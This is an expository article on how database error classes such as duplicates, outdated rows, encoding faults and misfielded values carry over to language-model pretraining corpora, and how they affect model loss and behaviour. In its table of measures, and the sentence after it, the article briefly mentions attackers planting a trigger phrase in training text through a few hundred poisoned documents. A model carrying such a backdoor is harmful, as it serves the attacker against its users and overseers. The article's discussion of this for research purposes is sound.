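# Database error classes in language model pretraining data, and which of them change model behaviour

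## Error classes in database research and the basics of pretraining

A database stores facts in tables, with one row for each employee, customer or product and one column for each of its properties. Any large database contains errors. Clerks mistype names, customers move without updating their addresses, and two merging companies each bring a row for the same client. Database researchers have been sorting these errors into classes since about 2000, and the longer lists now have more than thirty classes.

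Developers first train a language model on a pretraining corpus, a body of text taken largely from the web and now often trillions of words long. The model learns to predict how the text continues. Like a database, the corpus has duplicates, broken characters, stale facts and statements that contradict one another. An error that would ruin a payroll run may have no effect on a language model or a considerable one, and researchers can find out by training models with and without it. The subject therefore combines error classes from database research with experiments that measure what each class does to a trained model.

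### Why databases need cleaning

Much of the early work grew out of data warehouses, central databases that companies fill from many separate systems and then query to make decisions. In *Data Cleaning*, an influential survey from 2000, Rahm and Do explain that duplicate or missing rows make a warehouse's statistics misleading, so managers act on wrong numbers. Combining sources makes the problem worse, because people built each source for their own purpose, with their own spellings, codes and units. Rahm and Do also stress the role of the schema, which defines the tables and columns in a database and the values each column may hold. Database software can reject a row that breaks the schema, but a plain file has no schema and can contain almost anything.

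Cleaning everything is impractical, so people need a standard for when data are clean enough. The usual standard is fitness for use, which Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues (2026), in *A Catalog of Data Errors*, take to mean that data are good enough for their intended purpose. Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond accuracy*, had earlier argued that firms focused too narrowly on accuracy, and they based their own account of data quality on surveys of people who use data. On this view, how much an error matters depends on how the data are used. For example, a customer table full of ten-year-old addresses is useless for posting letters but suitable for studying where customers lived ten years ago.

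In 2011 Li, Peng and Kennedy, in *A Rule Based Taxonomy of Dirty Data*, turned the same idea into a procedure. A company ranks the kinds of quality it needs, works out which error types damage each kind, and fixes those errors in order of priority as far as its budget allows. Their example is a telephone company whose customers read their bills online. The company most needs its values to be current and accurate, so it repairs outdated records, misspellings and impossible values first and leaves duplicates for later. Developers of language models face the same choice with trillions of words of training data.

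### The taxonomies from 2000 to 2026

Rahm and Do distinguish errors within a single source from errors that appear when several sources are combined. They also distinguish schema-level errors, which a better table design or a stricter rule could have prevented, from instance-level errors, which are in the values themselves and which no schema would prevent.

In Rahm and Do's examples, the birth date 30.13.70 is a schema-level fault, because there is no thirteenth month and a rule on permissible dates would have rejected it. The city "Liipzig", a misspelling of Leipzig, is an instance-level fault, because the column accepts any string of letters. A row with "Germany" as its city has a valid value in the wrong column, which they call a misfielded value. Two rows for John Smith, one with the birth date 12.02.70 and the other with 12.12.70, contradict each other if they describe the same man.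 Two rows for "John Smith" and "J. Smith" that agree on everything else are duplicates. An employee row that points to department 127, which does not exist, breaks a schema rule, while a row that points to department 17, an existing department but the wrong one, does not.

Rahm and Do merge two customer tables from different sources by hand. Each table may be sound on its own, and the errors appear only when the two are combined. Kristen Smith of South Fork is number 11 in the first table, while Kris L. Smith, apparently the same woman, is number 493 in the second. Number 24 is Christian Smith in the first table and Christoph Smith, a different man in Chicago, in the second. One table codes sex as 0 and 1, the other as F and M.

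In *A Taxonomy of Dirty Data*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2003) arranged 33 types of dirty data as a tree. Anyone labelling a fault first asks whether data are missing and, if not, whether they are wrong. Data that are neither may still be unusable, for instance because two offices write the same value in different ways. The tree is thorough but cumbersome. Its deepest branch has six layers, as Qin, Li and Merlo (2024) note in *Wrangling Data Issues to be Wrangled*. Bhadauria and colleagues object that some of the 33 types, such as the "lost update", describe mishaps inside the database software that can cause errors, rather than the errors themselves.

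In 2005, Oliveira and colleagues classified errors from the bottom up, starting with a single value in a single row, moving to whole columns, rows and tables, and ending with faults between sources. They listed 35 types, but that total includes repeats. Bhadauria and colleagues found that one type, a value outside its permitted range, was entered six times at different levels. Such counts also depend heavily on who makes them. Li and colleagues, whose own list has 38 types, credit Rahm and Do with 19, while Bhadauria and colleagues credit them with 14.

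Later lists of error classes were shorter. Qin and colleagues reviewed work from the decade to 2023 and found that error-detection tools often use about four classes, such as outliers, duplicates, rule violations and pattern violations. Short lists are quick to apply, but the classes overlap. A duplicate row also violates the rule that rows must be unique, so two people can label the same fault differently and both be right.

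*A Catalog of Data Errors*, from April 2026, attempts to be thorough while keeping its categories distinct. Bhadauria and colleagues merged the earlier lists, added types those lists had left out, and sorted the resulting 35 by how the fault shows itself, as missing, incorrect or redundant data. Missing data include absent values, absent rows and samples that leave out part of a population. Incorrect data take up most of the catalog, from typos and broken encodings to wrong units and outdated rows. Redundant data include duplicates and also irrelevant rows, which the catalog counts as redundant because they could be removed without loss. The catalog also warns that duplicates create an illusion of having more information than there is. A manager who wants a sample of 200 employees from Berlin, and draws some of them twice, believes the sample is complete when people are missing from it. The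 warning applies well to text too.

In September 2026, *The Missing Pieces in Classic and Modern Data Error Classification*, by Nascimento and da Silva, proposed three additions to the list: abbreviations with several readings, such as "Ant." for Anthony or Antonia; rows that conflict with outside reference data, such as the country code PT beside the name Spain; and units that differ between sources, such as salaries in dollars and in euros. The catalog already treats ambiguous abbreviations as a form of semantically ambiguous data and has a class for incorrect units, so the gap is narrower than the title suggests. Much of the disagreement is about how finely to divide errors into classes.

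### Errors, indicators and quality dimensions

Bhadauria and colleagues give most types a formal definition, and the definitions share one device. They write M(e) for whatever a database element e ought to represent in the real world. If t.a.v is the value stored in column a of row t, the value is in error when

t.a.v ≠ M(t.a).

Several classes follow from small changes to this formula. A row is outdated when it matches the state of the world at an earlier time τ′ but not at the present time τ. Rows are duplicates when M maps them to the same real-world entity, even if their wording differs. A table has missing rows when it doesn't cover every entity it should. A row is irrelevant when it represents nothing the table is supposed to hold.

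A data error is a mismatch between what the database holds and what it should hold. An error indicator is a pattern that may be a sign of such a mismatch, but someone has to judge whether it is one. Outliers are the simplest case. In the catalog's example database, most employees earn between 40,000 and 80,000, and the head of security earns 205,000. That salary looks like a mistake, but the catalog also lists the correct values, which show that it is accurate. Bias is an indicator for a similar reason, since a breast-cancer dataset with few men may just reflect who gets the disease.

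Broken dependencies between columns are also indicators. If two rows have the same employee number but different email addresses, something is wrong, but you can't tell from the rows alone which address is right. The same is true of John Smith's two birth dates. The catalog has no separate class for contradictions because earlier authors had used the word "contradiction" for different things. It puts them under duplicates and under violations of functional dependencies, which are rules that one column's value determines another's.

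These lists describe concrete faults. Managers more often speak of quality dimensions, which are properties of a whole dataset. Wang and Strong sorted the dimensions that users care about into four groups, covering the quality of the data themselves, their quality for the task at hand, how they are represented, and how accessible they are. Li and colleagues define five dimensions. Accuracy is closeness to the correct value. Completeness is the degree to which everything that should have a value has one. Currentness, which other authors call timeliness, means being correct at the present moment. Consistency means obeying all the constraints, and uniqueness means that no entity appears more than once.

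Many error classes correspond to quality dimensions. For example, a missing value lowers completeness, and an outdated row lowers currentness. For experiments on models, the concrete classes are the more useful starting point, because an experimenter can add a specific fault to a corpus, such as a thousand duplicate documents, and train on the result. Reducing a corpus's quality by five per cent would still require deciding which fault to add. Bhadauria and colleagues also say that nobody has yet produced a clear and full mapping between error types, dimensions and the metrics for them.

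### What the taxonomies take for granted

The catalog covers only relational databases, which are made of linked tables. Bhadauria and colleagues leave text documents to future work, as do Nascimento and da Silva. This limit matters because the definitions depend on features of tables that running text mostly lacks.

The most visible of these is the schema. "Germany" is an error in the John Smith type of table only because it is in the city column, and a sentence has no columns. Similarly, a value can be out of range only if someone has set a range. The taxonomies also assume that each record represents one real-world entity, such as a person or a department, and their definitions of duplicate and irrelevant rows depend on this. Finally, they assume that there is a correct value, known or at least knowable, to compare with the stored one. For example, identifying a salary as outdated requires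 some idea of the current salary.

Few web pages come with a schema, a single subject or a set of known correct values. This affects the spelling and encoding classes least, because the catalog defines them by reference to a vocabulary and the surrounding words, which ordinary text supplies. The other classes need substitutes for the missing parts of their definitions. For example, the closest equivalent to a database record in a pretraining corpus is a document.

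### How pretraining works

Pretraining begins with a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word or a few bytes. Common words usually get their own token, and the tokenizer splits rare names into several. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Their starting corpus of English web pages was roughly 3 trillion tokens, or 15 terabytes, which is about five bytes per token.

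The model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Ardalani and colleagues trained models with between 100 million and 8 billion of them. At each position in a text, the model receives the tokens so far and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that does come next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.61. The program adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, then moves on to the next batch of text. In these experiments, a batch held about a million tokens, and the program used each text once.

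The average penalty over a text of n tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is the loss:

loss = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Here p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to token xᵢ given the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all n positions. Lower scores are better, and a model that assigned equal probability to each of 128,000 tokens would score about 11.8.

This procedure has no counterpart to M(e). It treats whatever token comes next in the corpus as the right answer, including the second "i" in "Liipzig", and it trains on false sentences in the same way as true ones. An error can therefore affect the model only by changing which tokens appear, how often, and in what context. This makes it doubtful that the error classes that matter in a bank's database will be the ones that change a model's behaviour.

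Experimenters care about held-out loss, the loss on text kept out of training, because a model can score well on its training text by memorising it. If the held-out text comes from the same noisy source as the training text, a model can lower its loss by learning to predict the noise. Ardalani and colleagues compare many versions of one corpus, so they measure loss on the original web text and on 16 other English collections, including books, medical abstracts and film subtitles.

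### The scaling law

Loss falls in a fairly regular way as models and corpora grow. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from size. The common form, in the notation that Ardalani and colleagues use for their fits, is

Loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows. The middle term is the loss due to limited data, and β sets how fast it shrinks as D grows. The coefficients A and B scale the two terms. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since text can't be predicted perfectly. The background section of the same paper attaches A and α to data, and B and β to model size, but the fitted values in its charts follow the version given here.

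Ardalani and colleagues start their fitting from constants found in earlier research: A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658 and E = 1.8. With these constants, a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens of text has a model term and a data term of about 0.36 each, and a predicted loss of 2.51. Doubling the text to 40 billion tokens cuts the data term to 0.28 and the loss to 2.43. More text could not bring this model's loss below 2.16, because the model term would not change.

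D counts tokens regardless of quality, so two billion tokens of clean prose and two billion tokens of garbage give the same D. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam and Chen, 2025) adds a quality parameter Q to the formula to account for the difference. Ardalani and colleagues keep the formula and refit all five constants for each version of the corpus. They find that cleaning changes every constant, sometimes in ways that work against each other.

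The fitted curve is more reliable over the range of the actual runs than its individual constants are. For web text under different filters, the fitted E ranges from 0.05 to 1.35. A value of 0.05 would mean that an ideal model could predict web pages almost without error, which is hard to believe. Estimates that extrapolate the curve far past the largest trained model are less reliable for the same reason.

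### When an error class changes behaviour

Two kinds of experiment can link a class of error to a change in a model. One is the injection experiment, which adds a known amount of one fault to otherwise fixed training data and compares the resulting models. Subramanyam and Chen, for example, corrupt their training text at several noise levels and track the loss at each. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) sets aside a fixed share of the training compute for repeated documents and varies how often each one repeats. It reports the damage as compute-equivalent loss, which is the share of compute that a run without repeats could save while still reaching the same held-out loss.

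An ablation instead leaves out or changes one cleaning step. Ardalani and colleagues filtered their web pages in stages, checking for offensive content, page debris such as placeholder text and stray code, how well linked a page is, and duplicates. They saved the corpus after each stage and trained a family of models on every version. In total, they trained more than 2,000 models on 23 datasets, some of which consist of text rewritten by a language model.

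Injected faults may not resemble natural ones. Random character noise, for example, differs from the errors left by a failed conversion between encodings. Ablation removes natural faults, but its filters always remove other text too, as when a filter against stray code discards programming tutorials. Filtering also shrinks the corpus, so enough text must remain for a fair comparison. Ardalani and colleagues' full pipeline keeps only about one per cent of the original text, so they started from 3 trillion tokens to ensure that even the smallest version could supply 30 billion. When injection and ablation agree about an error class, the evidence is much stronger than from either one alone.

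From here on, a class of error counts as changing model behaviour if an injection experiment or an ablation moves a stated measure by more than the spread between runs that differ only in their random seed. The training program uses the seed to generate the starting parameters and the order of the documents, so changing only the seed produces a slightly different model. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures this spread as the standard deviation of final scores over several runs, and treats the effect of starting parameters separately from that of document order.

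The spread in loss between runs is small. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training five models of 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, with a standard deviation in loss of 0.0082 when both the starting parameters and the data order varied. Varying only the starting parameters gave 0.0076 and varying only the order gave 0.0072, so either source alone produces most of the spread. If someone compares a single run with a fault to a single run without it, the chance difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.012. Chance could easily produce a gap of 0.01, but the gap of 0.08 from doubling the text in the worked example is much larger than chance would normally produce.

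Benchmark scores, the share of correct answers on a fixed set of test questions, are less steady. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results for 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. Accuracy varied greatly between seeds, even with the document order held fixed. It was relatively stable on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the sensible ending to a short description.

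Changing the random seed can reverse the sign of a result, so a single run can show a small harm or a small benefit by chance. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a short phase of training on artificial data helps before ordinary pretraining begins. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the measured effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points over three seeds, while the models trained without that phase differed from each other by 1.6 points. The large gains on HellaSwag appeared with every seed.

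Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the variation between training runs. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports running the last 10 per cent of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training three times, each on different text. The average over ten benchmarks stayed between 55.5 and 55.7, although single benchmarks moved by more than a point. The three models shared the first 90 per cent of their training, so fully separate runs would probably have differed more.

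Repeated training runs are mostly too expensive at the sizes that companies use. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) trained 45 new models, nine seeds at each of five sizes, but the largest had only 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent from seed to seed, apart from a few outlier runs. *Signal and Noise* proposes estimating noise from the variation among the last few saved copies of a single run instead. Many comparisons of training data therefore rest on one run per condition, with a noise estimate taken from smaller models or from the end of the same run. Small effects in such comparisons may be noise, though large ones usually hold up.

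The measures themselves are these:

| Measure | What the experimenter records |
| --- | --- |
| Held-out loss | Average next-token penalty on text kept out of training |
| Benchmark scores | Share of correct answers on fixed test questions |
| Memorisation | How much specific training text the model can reproduce or recognise |
| Factual answers | Which answer the model gives where the corpus holds an old, a false or a disputed one |
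| Response to a planted trigger | Whether a phrase that an attacker put into the training text sets off the attacker's chosen output |
| Training stability | Whether the loss falls smoothly, jumps or runs away during training |

Different measures of model behaviour need not agree. A few hundred documents among billions barely change an average over all text, yet they may be enough to plant a trigger. Chance also affects the measures differently. A model that has never seen a long random string is very unlikely to produce it by luck, so a single run can give convincing evidence of memorisation. A single failed run, however, is weak evidence about the training text, because some runs become unstable with no fault in the data, as van der Wal and colleagues' outliers show.

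The best filtered corpus can also depend on model size. In Ardalani and colleagues' experiments, the loss curves for the filtered corpora crossed, so the version with the lowest loss in small models could have a higher loss than another in larger ones. A result at 300 million parameters is evidence about models of roughly that size, and it needs support from larger runs before anyone applies it to a model a thousand times bigger.

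## Which database error classes occur in pretraining corpora

Most error classes from the database taxonomies also occur in web text, some in altered form. The exceptions are mainly classes that depend on a schema. Each step in cleaning web pages for a corpus removes errors of some classes and can add errors of others.

Few developers document that route in full. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, publishes the training data for its Olmo 3 models and the code that prepared that data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the pretraining corpus, Dolma 3, was built. Ordinary web pages supply about three quarters of its 6 trillion tokens.

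### One page through the Dolma 3 pipeline

The organisation Common Crawl regularly downloads a large part of the web and publishes the results. Ettinger and colleagues began with 104 of these dumps, none later than 2024. Using many dumps reduces missing records, since a page absent from one may be in another. It also creates duplicate and outdated records. For example, a museum's web page may be in dozens of dumps, and the older copies give the opening hours of earlier years.

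Each copy is a file of HTML, the code that tells a browser how to display the page. An extraction program strips out the code and keeps the text. It also tries to remove the menu and the cookie notice, which are the nearest equivalent of a misfielded value because they are valid text in the wrong place. If they stay in, they are mixed into the text about the museum's history. Extraction can also create errors, since the program may drop the table of opening hours, which leaves a missing value, or decode the page with the wrong character set, which produces an incorrect encoding. Common Crawl also offers ready-made text, but the Turkish pipeline in *MoganBert-TR* (2026) does not use it because it still contains menus and other boilerplate. Some pipelines then delete individual lines, such as navigation links and social media counters, according to *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025).

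Ettinger and colleagues next filter for quality. They discard pages from a list of spam and adult sites, then pages that are too short or too long, have too many symbols or too few letters, repeat themselves heavily, or contain common spam phrases. A small classifier then identifies each page's language, and they keep only the English pages. Together with a final check on individual sentences, these rules cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. The rules are meant to remove irrelevant data, but they also cause missing records. For example, a filter could easily discard a page that is mostly opening hours, because it is short and full of digits.

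In a multilingual corpus, language identification filters pages and also gives each one a language label. The labels are in effect a new column, and a wrong label is an incorrect value in that column. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built a corpus covering more than 1,000 languages and found that no single confidence threshold suited them all. They set each language's threshold one standard deviation below the median of the classifier's confidence scores, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9.

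Deduplication follows, in three stages. In the first, Ettinger and colleagues compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, for every document and keep one document per fingerprint. That took the corpus from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. The second stage looks for near duplicates with MinHash, a method that estimates how much wording two documents share without comparing every pair. In FineWeb2's version, a program breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five words and computes 14 groups of 8 hashes from them. Two documents match if all eight hashes agree in at least one group. Let s be the number of distinct sequences found in both documents, divided by the number found in either. The probability of a match is then

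1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

A pair with s = 0.5 has a 5 per cent chance of matching, a pair with s = 0.75 has a 77 per cent chance, and a pair with s = 0.9 is almost certain to match. Unlike the database definition, MinHash matches texts by their wording, so it would not match two guidebook entries that different writers wrote about the museum.

Ettinger and colleagues keep the most recently crawled document from each cluster of near duplicates, which also removes some outdated data. If the museum changes only its hours, the old and new pages are near duplicates and only the new one is kept. If it rewrites the whole page, both versions stay in the corpus and contradict each other. The rule can also keep outdated data, because the crawl date is not the date of writing. If a travel site copied the old page and the crawler visited that site last, the copy with the outdated hours is kept.

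The third stage deletes repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, keeping at least one copy of each in the corpus. It removed 14 per cent of the remaining text. It also deletes short stretches between two repeated passages, so it could delete a line of opening hours between a long menu and a long cookie notice.

Personal data come closest to what Bhadauria and colleagues call legal rule violations, such as a company using its employees' emergency contacts for advertising. Ettinger and colleagues screen their second-largest source, academic PDFs, for such data. One language model checks the first page for sensitive details, and a smaller one identifies the document type. A conference paper that names its authors' employers may stay because it was written for the public, but a bank statement with the same details is removed. This screening removed 4.9 per cent of the PDFs. Their main account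 of the web pages describes no such step, so the curator's phone number would probably remain. Other pipelines, including the one in *MoganBert-TR*, mask personal data in web text, and replacing a number with a placeholder creates a missing value.

Finally, the developers mix their sources. Ettinger and colleagues sort the web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, then use many small test models to choose the proportions. They drop many low-scoring pages and may repeat the highest-scoring ones up to seven times, so they deliberately reintroduce some duplicates after removing them. Mixing also brings back the problem that Rahm and Do illustrated with two customer tables, which were sound separately but had errors once combined. Dolma 3's web pages run to December 2024, but its copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, so an encyclopedia article and a news page may name different holders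 of the same office. One of its mathematics sources is a reprocessed part of Common Crawl, so a page can enter twice in different versions. The final mix contains text from 3.15 billion web documents, about 1.2 per cent of the starting number.

### The classes compared

Matching the classes in Bhadauria and colleagues' catalog to text takes some judgement. In the comparison below, a class carries over if the same fault occurs in text and a reader could recognise it in much the same way. A class changes form if text has a similar fault but lacks the column, key or rule in the database definition. Closely related types share a row. The database examples come from the catalog.

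| Error class | Example in a database | Counterpart in text | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate row | One certificate under two codes, C_HANATEC_18 and C-HANATEC-18 | One article on many sites, or one page in many crawls | Carries over |
| Incorrect encoding | "Müller" garbled by a conversion to HTML | Garbled accents, punctuation or whole scripts | Carries over |
| Misspelling, typo, misscan | "Müller" scanned as "Moller" | The same slips, especially in scanned books | Carries over |
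| Outdated data | A salary that nobody updated after a ten per cent rise | Old prices, opening hours or office-holders | Carries over |
| Biased data | A certificate table that omits many contract staff | Too much text from some languages, periods or subjects | Carries over |
| Outlier | A salary of 205,000 among much lower ones | A document of unusual length | Carries over, as an indicator |
| Missing row | No training records for the staff of an acquired start-up | Pages that no crawler reached or that a filter deleted | Changes form: no list of what should be there |
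| Missing value, open or disguised | A blank hire date, or a made-up tax number | Empty documents, "access denied" notices, masked names | Changes form |
| Misfielded value | Part of the surname D'Angelo in the hire-date column | Menus, bylines and cookie notices inside the body text | Changes form |
| Word transposition | "Bond James" for "James Bond" | Lines from a two-column PDF in the wrong order | Changes form |
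| Irrelevant row | A Microsoft certificate in a table for SAP certificates | Spam, keyword lists, pages in an unwanted language | Changes form: the developer sets the scope |
| Invalid value, incorrect unit | A salary of −65,000, or one in dollars in a euro column | A false statement | Changes form: no range or unit to check against |
| Functional dependency violation | One employee number with two email addresses | Two pages that contradict each other | Changes form: no key links the pages |
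| Legal rule violation | Emergency contacts reused for advertising | Personal data on crawled pages | Changes form |
| Incorrect reference | An employee linked to department 10 instead of 30 | At most a wrong link or citation | Mostly lapses |
| Syntax or domain violation | 20.08.2024 in a column for dates like 20/08/2024 | Broken code or data files, nothing in prose | Mostly lapses |
| Uniqueness violation | Two rows with one address in a unique email column | None | No counterpart |
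| Synonym | "GER", "DE" and "Germany" in one column | None, since varied wording is normal | No counterpart |
| Cyclic dependency | Two employees who are each other's manager | None | No counterpart |
| Business or administrator rule violation | An employee in two departments where the firm allows one | None | No counterpart |

The error classes that don't apply to pretraining corpora are mostly those that depend on comparing a value with a rule in the schema. An email address can appear a thousand times in a corpus without breaking a rule, because nobody declared that it must be unique. Computer code is a partial exception, since programming languages have strict grammars. Ettinger and colleagues filtered Python files for syntax errors for a later stage of training, much as a database would reject a malformed date.

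### How common the errors are

In the first broad comparison of corpora, *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) ran sixteen analyses on ten English corpora, including C4, The Pile and RedPajama, which developers used for well-known models of the time. They found that over 60 per cent of the documents in The Pile, and about half of those in RedPajama, had an exact copy elsewhere in the same corpus. The Pile's compilers had deliberately oversampled some sources. C4 had no exact duplicates left but many near duplicates, such as pages from a phone-lookup site that differed only in the number. Elazar and colleagues found these by looking for suspiciously common document lengths, so outliers are useful indicators in text too.

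In The Pile, 139 million documents belonged to 64.6 million groups of identical texts, so keeping one document per group would delete about 74 million, or 35 per cent of the corpus, not 60. The 67 per cent in Dolma 3's first stage is the share deleted, so that pool was far more repetitive than The Pile. For the institute's earlier corpus, *Dolma* (2024) reports that removing repeated web addresses deleted 53.2 per cent of documents and removing identical texts deleted 14.9 per cent of the rest, about 60 per cent in total. Some pages deleted by address must have been older or newer versions with different text.

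Unlike other errors, duplication can also be a sign of quality. Penedo and colleagues recorded how many near copies each document had before deduplication, then checked which documents their quality filters rejected. In French, the filters rejected pages with no copies and the most-copied pages at above-average rates, and rejected pages with a moderate number of copies least often. They found the same pattern in most of the other languages they checked.

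Some of the duplicates that Elazar and colleagues found are disguised missing values. The most common text in OSCAR, another web corpus, is a notice telling visitors to register before logging in, which appears 1.8 million times. Many duplicates were automatic replies from sites that had blocked the crawler, so the corpus contains that reply instead of the page. Only 7,533 of The Pile's 210 million documents were empty.

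Leftover page code was among the most frequent ten-token sequences. One of these was "amp" repeated ten times, which is typical of software that repeatedly converts the "&" sign to its HTML code. Personal data were also common. Elazar and colleagues estimated that mC4-en, the largest corpus, contained 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. The email search was right in 92 of 100 cases checked by hand, but the phone search in only 66. None of the sixteen analyses counts outdated, false or contradictory statements.

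Corpora in smaller languages have had worse problems. In 2022, Kreutzer and colleagues examined multilingual datasets and found many in which less than half the text was usable and 15 with no usable text (cited in *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026). One cause is that language identification fails when a language is rare. If one page in 10,000 is in a small language, and the classifier wrongly assigns that language to one in 1,000 of the others, it will collect about ten wrong pages for every right one.

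Penedo and colleagues found that this still happened in 2025. Before their last filter, more than 90 per cent of the text in some small-language corpora was in a related, larger language. In about a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10 per cent of documents contained none of the words distinctive of the language. Filtering with lists of those words raised the share of correctly labelled pages by almost 30 per cent for some languages in a manual check. The final corpora were still biased, with more than half the documents coming from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia in 70 per cent of the 1,868 combinations of language and script.

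Scanning introduces its own errors into text. *Common Corpus* includes about 2 trillion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text, some of it from centuries-old books and newspapers. Langlais and colleagues had to develop software to correct scanning errors in these, and some originals had deteriorated beyond recovery.

### What the leading laboratories disclose about cleaning

The companies with the strongest models reveal much less. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025), by the European digital-policy group Open Future, complained that OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their training data in model cards, the documents that accompany a release. But the EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" public summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025)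 contains the standard form.

The form barely covers data errors. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the summaries are meant to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and data protection. The form's section on data processing has fields for copyright opt-outs and illegal content, and an optional field for anything else, but none for duplicates, garbled text or outdated pages.

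OpenAI filed its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) in September. The company lists Common Crawl as a source and puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens. It mentions quality filtering, deduplication, safety filtering and steps to reduce personal information. It says it may use keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers against illegal content. It wrote "N/A" in the optional field on processing. It does not give thresholds, the order of steps or the share of text removed. It also does not say whether it looks for near duplicates or which copy it keeps, although it collected its crawled data from about March 2013 to May 2026.

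California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires developers to disclose whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified their datasets, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. In its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, OpenAI answers in two sentences that it uses "a variety of techniques" to improve its models' performance and accuracy, and that it takes steps to reduce personal information. The law does not define how much detail is enough, as the trade outlet PYMNTS points out, and companies regard their treatment of training data as valuable intellectual property. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected other developers to model their disclosures on those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

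Other companies have also filed EU summaries, including Google, which published one for its Gemini 3 Pro models in July 2026. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has found 80 summaries, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* criticises the vague and incomplete information in them. Its earlier review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, quotes Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it does. Outsiders can tell that OpenAI removes duplicates and filters its text, but not how many errors remain. Figures from open corpora are at best a rough guide to commercial corpora.

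### Why frequency and regularity matter more than presence

A payroll program pays each person from one row, so a single wrong row is enough to cause a wrong payment. When a language model is trained, each parameter update averages over a batch of text, and what other documents contain in similar contexts can outweigh an error in one document.

For a context that recurs often, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation follows. Suppose writers misspell a certain word 1 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistake, the best prediction assigns that misspelling a probability of 1 per cent, and if they make a hundred different mistakes equally often, it assigns each 0.01 per cent. In both cases the correct spelling keeps 99 per cent, so the extra loss on clean text is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, at that word. If half the pages about an event give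 the same wrong year and the rest give the right one, the extra loss at the year is 0.69, and the model is as likely to produce the wrong year as the right one.

Regular errors are also easier to learn. A model can learn to continue the login notice in OSCAR word for word because it appears 1.8 million times with the same wording, whereas no model can predict a random typo. A seemingly trivial footer may therefore take up more of the training than thousands of scattered mistakes.

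Averaging also explains why developers can use crude remedies. A bank has to correct a customer's address, because deleting the row would lose the customer's record. Pipelines mostly delete faulty pages, since losing one good page among billions seldom matters. Corrections, such as those to scanned books in *Common Corpus*, are the exception. Averaging protects least against errors about rare subjects. If only three pages in the corpus give the museum's opening hours and one is out of date, the error makes up a third of the evidence.

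## What repeated documents cost in general performance

Repeated documents can waste a large share of a model's training compute, sometimes about three times the share used on the repeats. The amount wasted depends mainly on how many copies each document has and what text would replace them.

### How programs find near duplicates

Most deduplication pipelines use MinHash, which estimates the share of distinct word sequences that two documents have in common. It applies several hash functions to each document's sequences and keeps only the smallest value from each function. The chance that two documents have the same smallest value for a given function equals the share of sequences they have in common, so a short list of these values per document is enough to estimate that share.

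A page of 100 words has 96 five-word sequences. Changing one word in the middle replaces five of them, so the old and new versions share 91 of 101 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.90. Changing three words that are far apart lowers the similarity to 0.73, just under the 0.75 that Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) set as their target in *The FineWeb Datasets*. Ardalani and colleagues used two-word sequences, which give a similarity of 0.89 after the same three changes. The same threshold can therefore remove much more text in one pipeline than in another.

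Matches also chain together, so if pages A and B both match page C, all three go into one cluster, even when A and B don't match each other. Penedo and colleagues keep one page from each cluster at random. Ardalani and colleagues keep the page that a language model predicts best, so their near-duplicate removal is partly a quality filter.

### Results up to 2023

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), by Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, made an early case for removing duplicates. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, by Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, credits it with showing that removing exact and near duplicates makes training more efficient. Removing them also made models less likely to reproduce training text.

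Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on mostly unique text, with a small part repeated many times. When they repeated 0.1 per cent of the data 100 times, so that it filled a tenth of the training tokens, a model with 800 million parameters did only as well as one with 400 million. In some runs, held-out loss rose partway through training. The repeats did the most damage to the parts of the network that copy patterns from earlier in the same text, and models also need those parts to handle new text.

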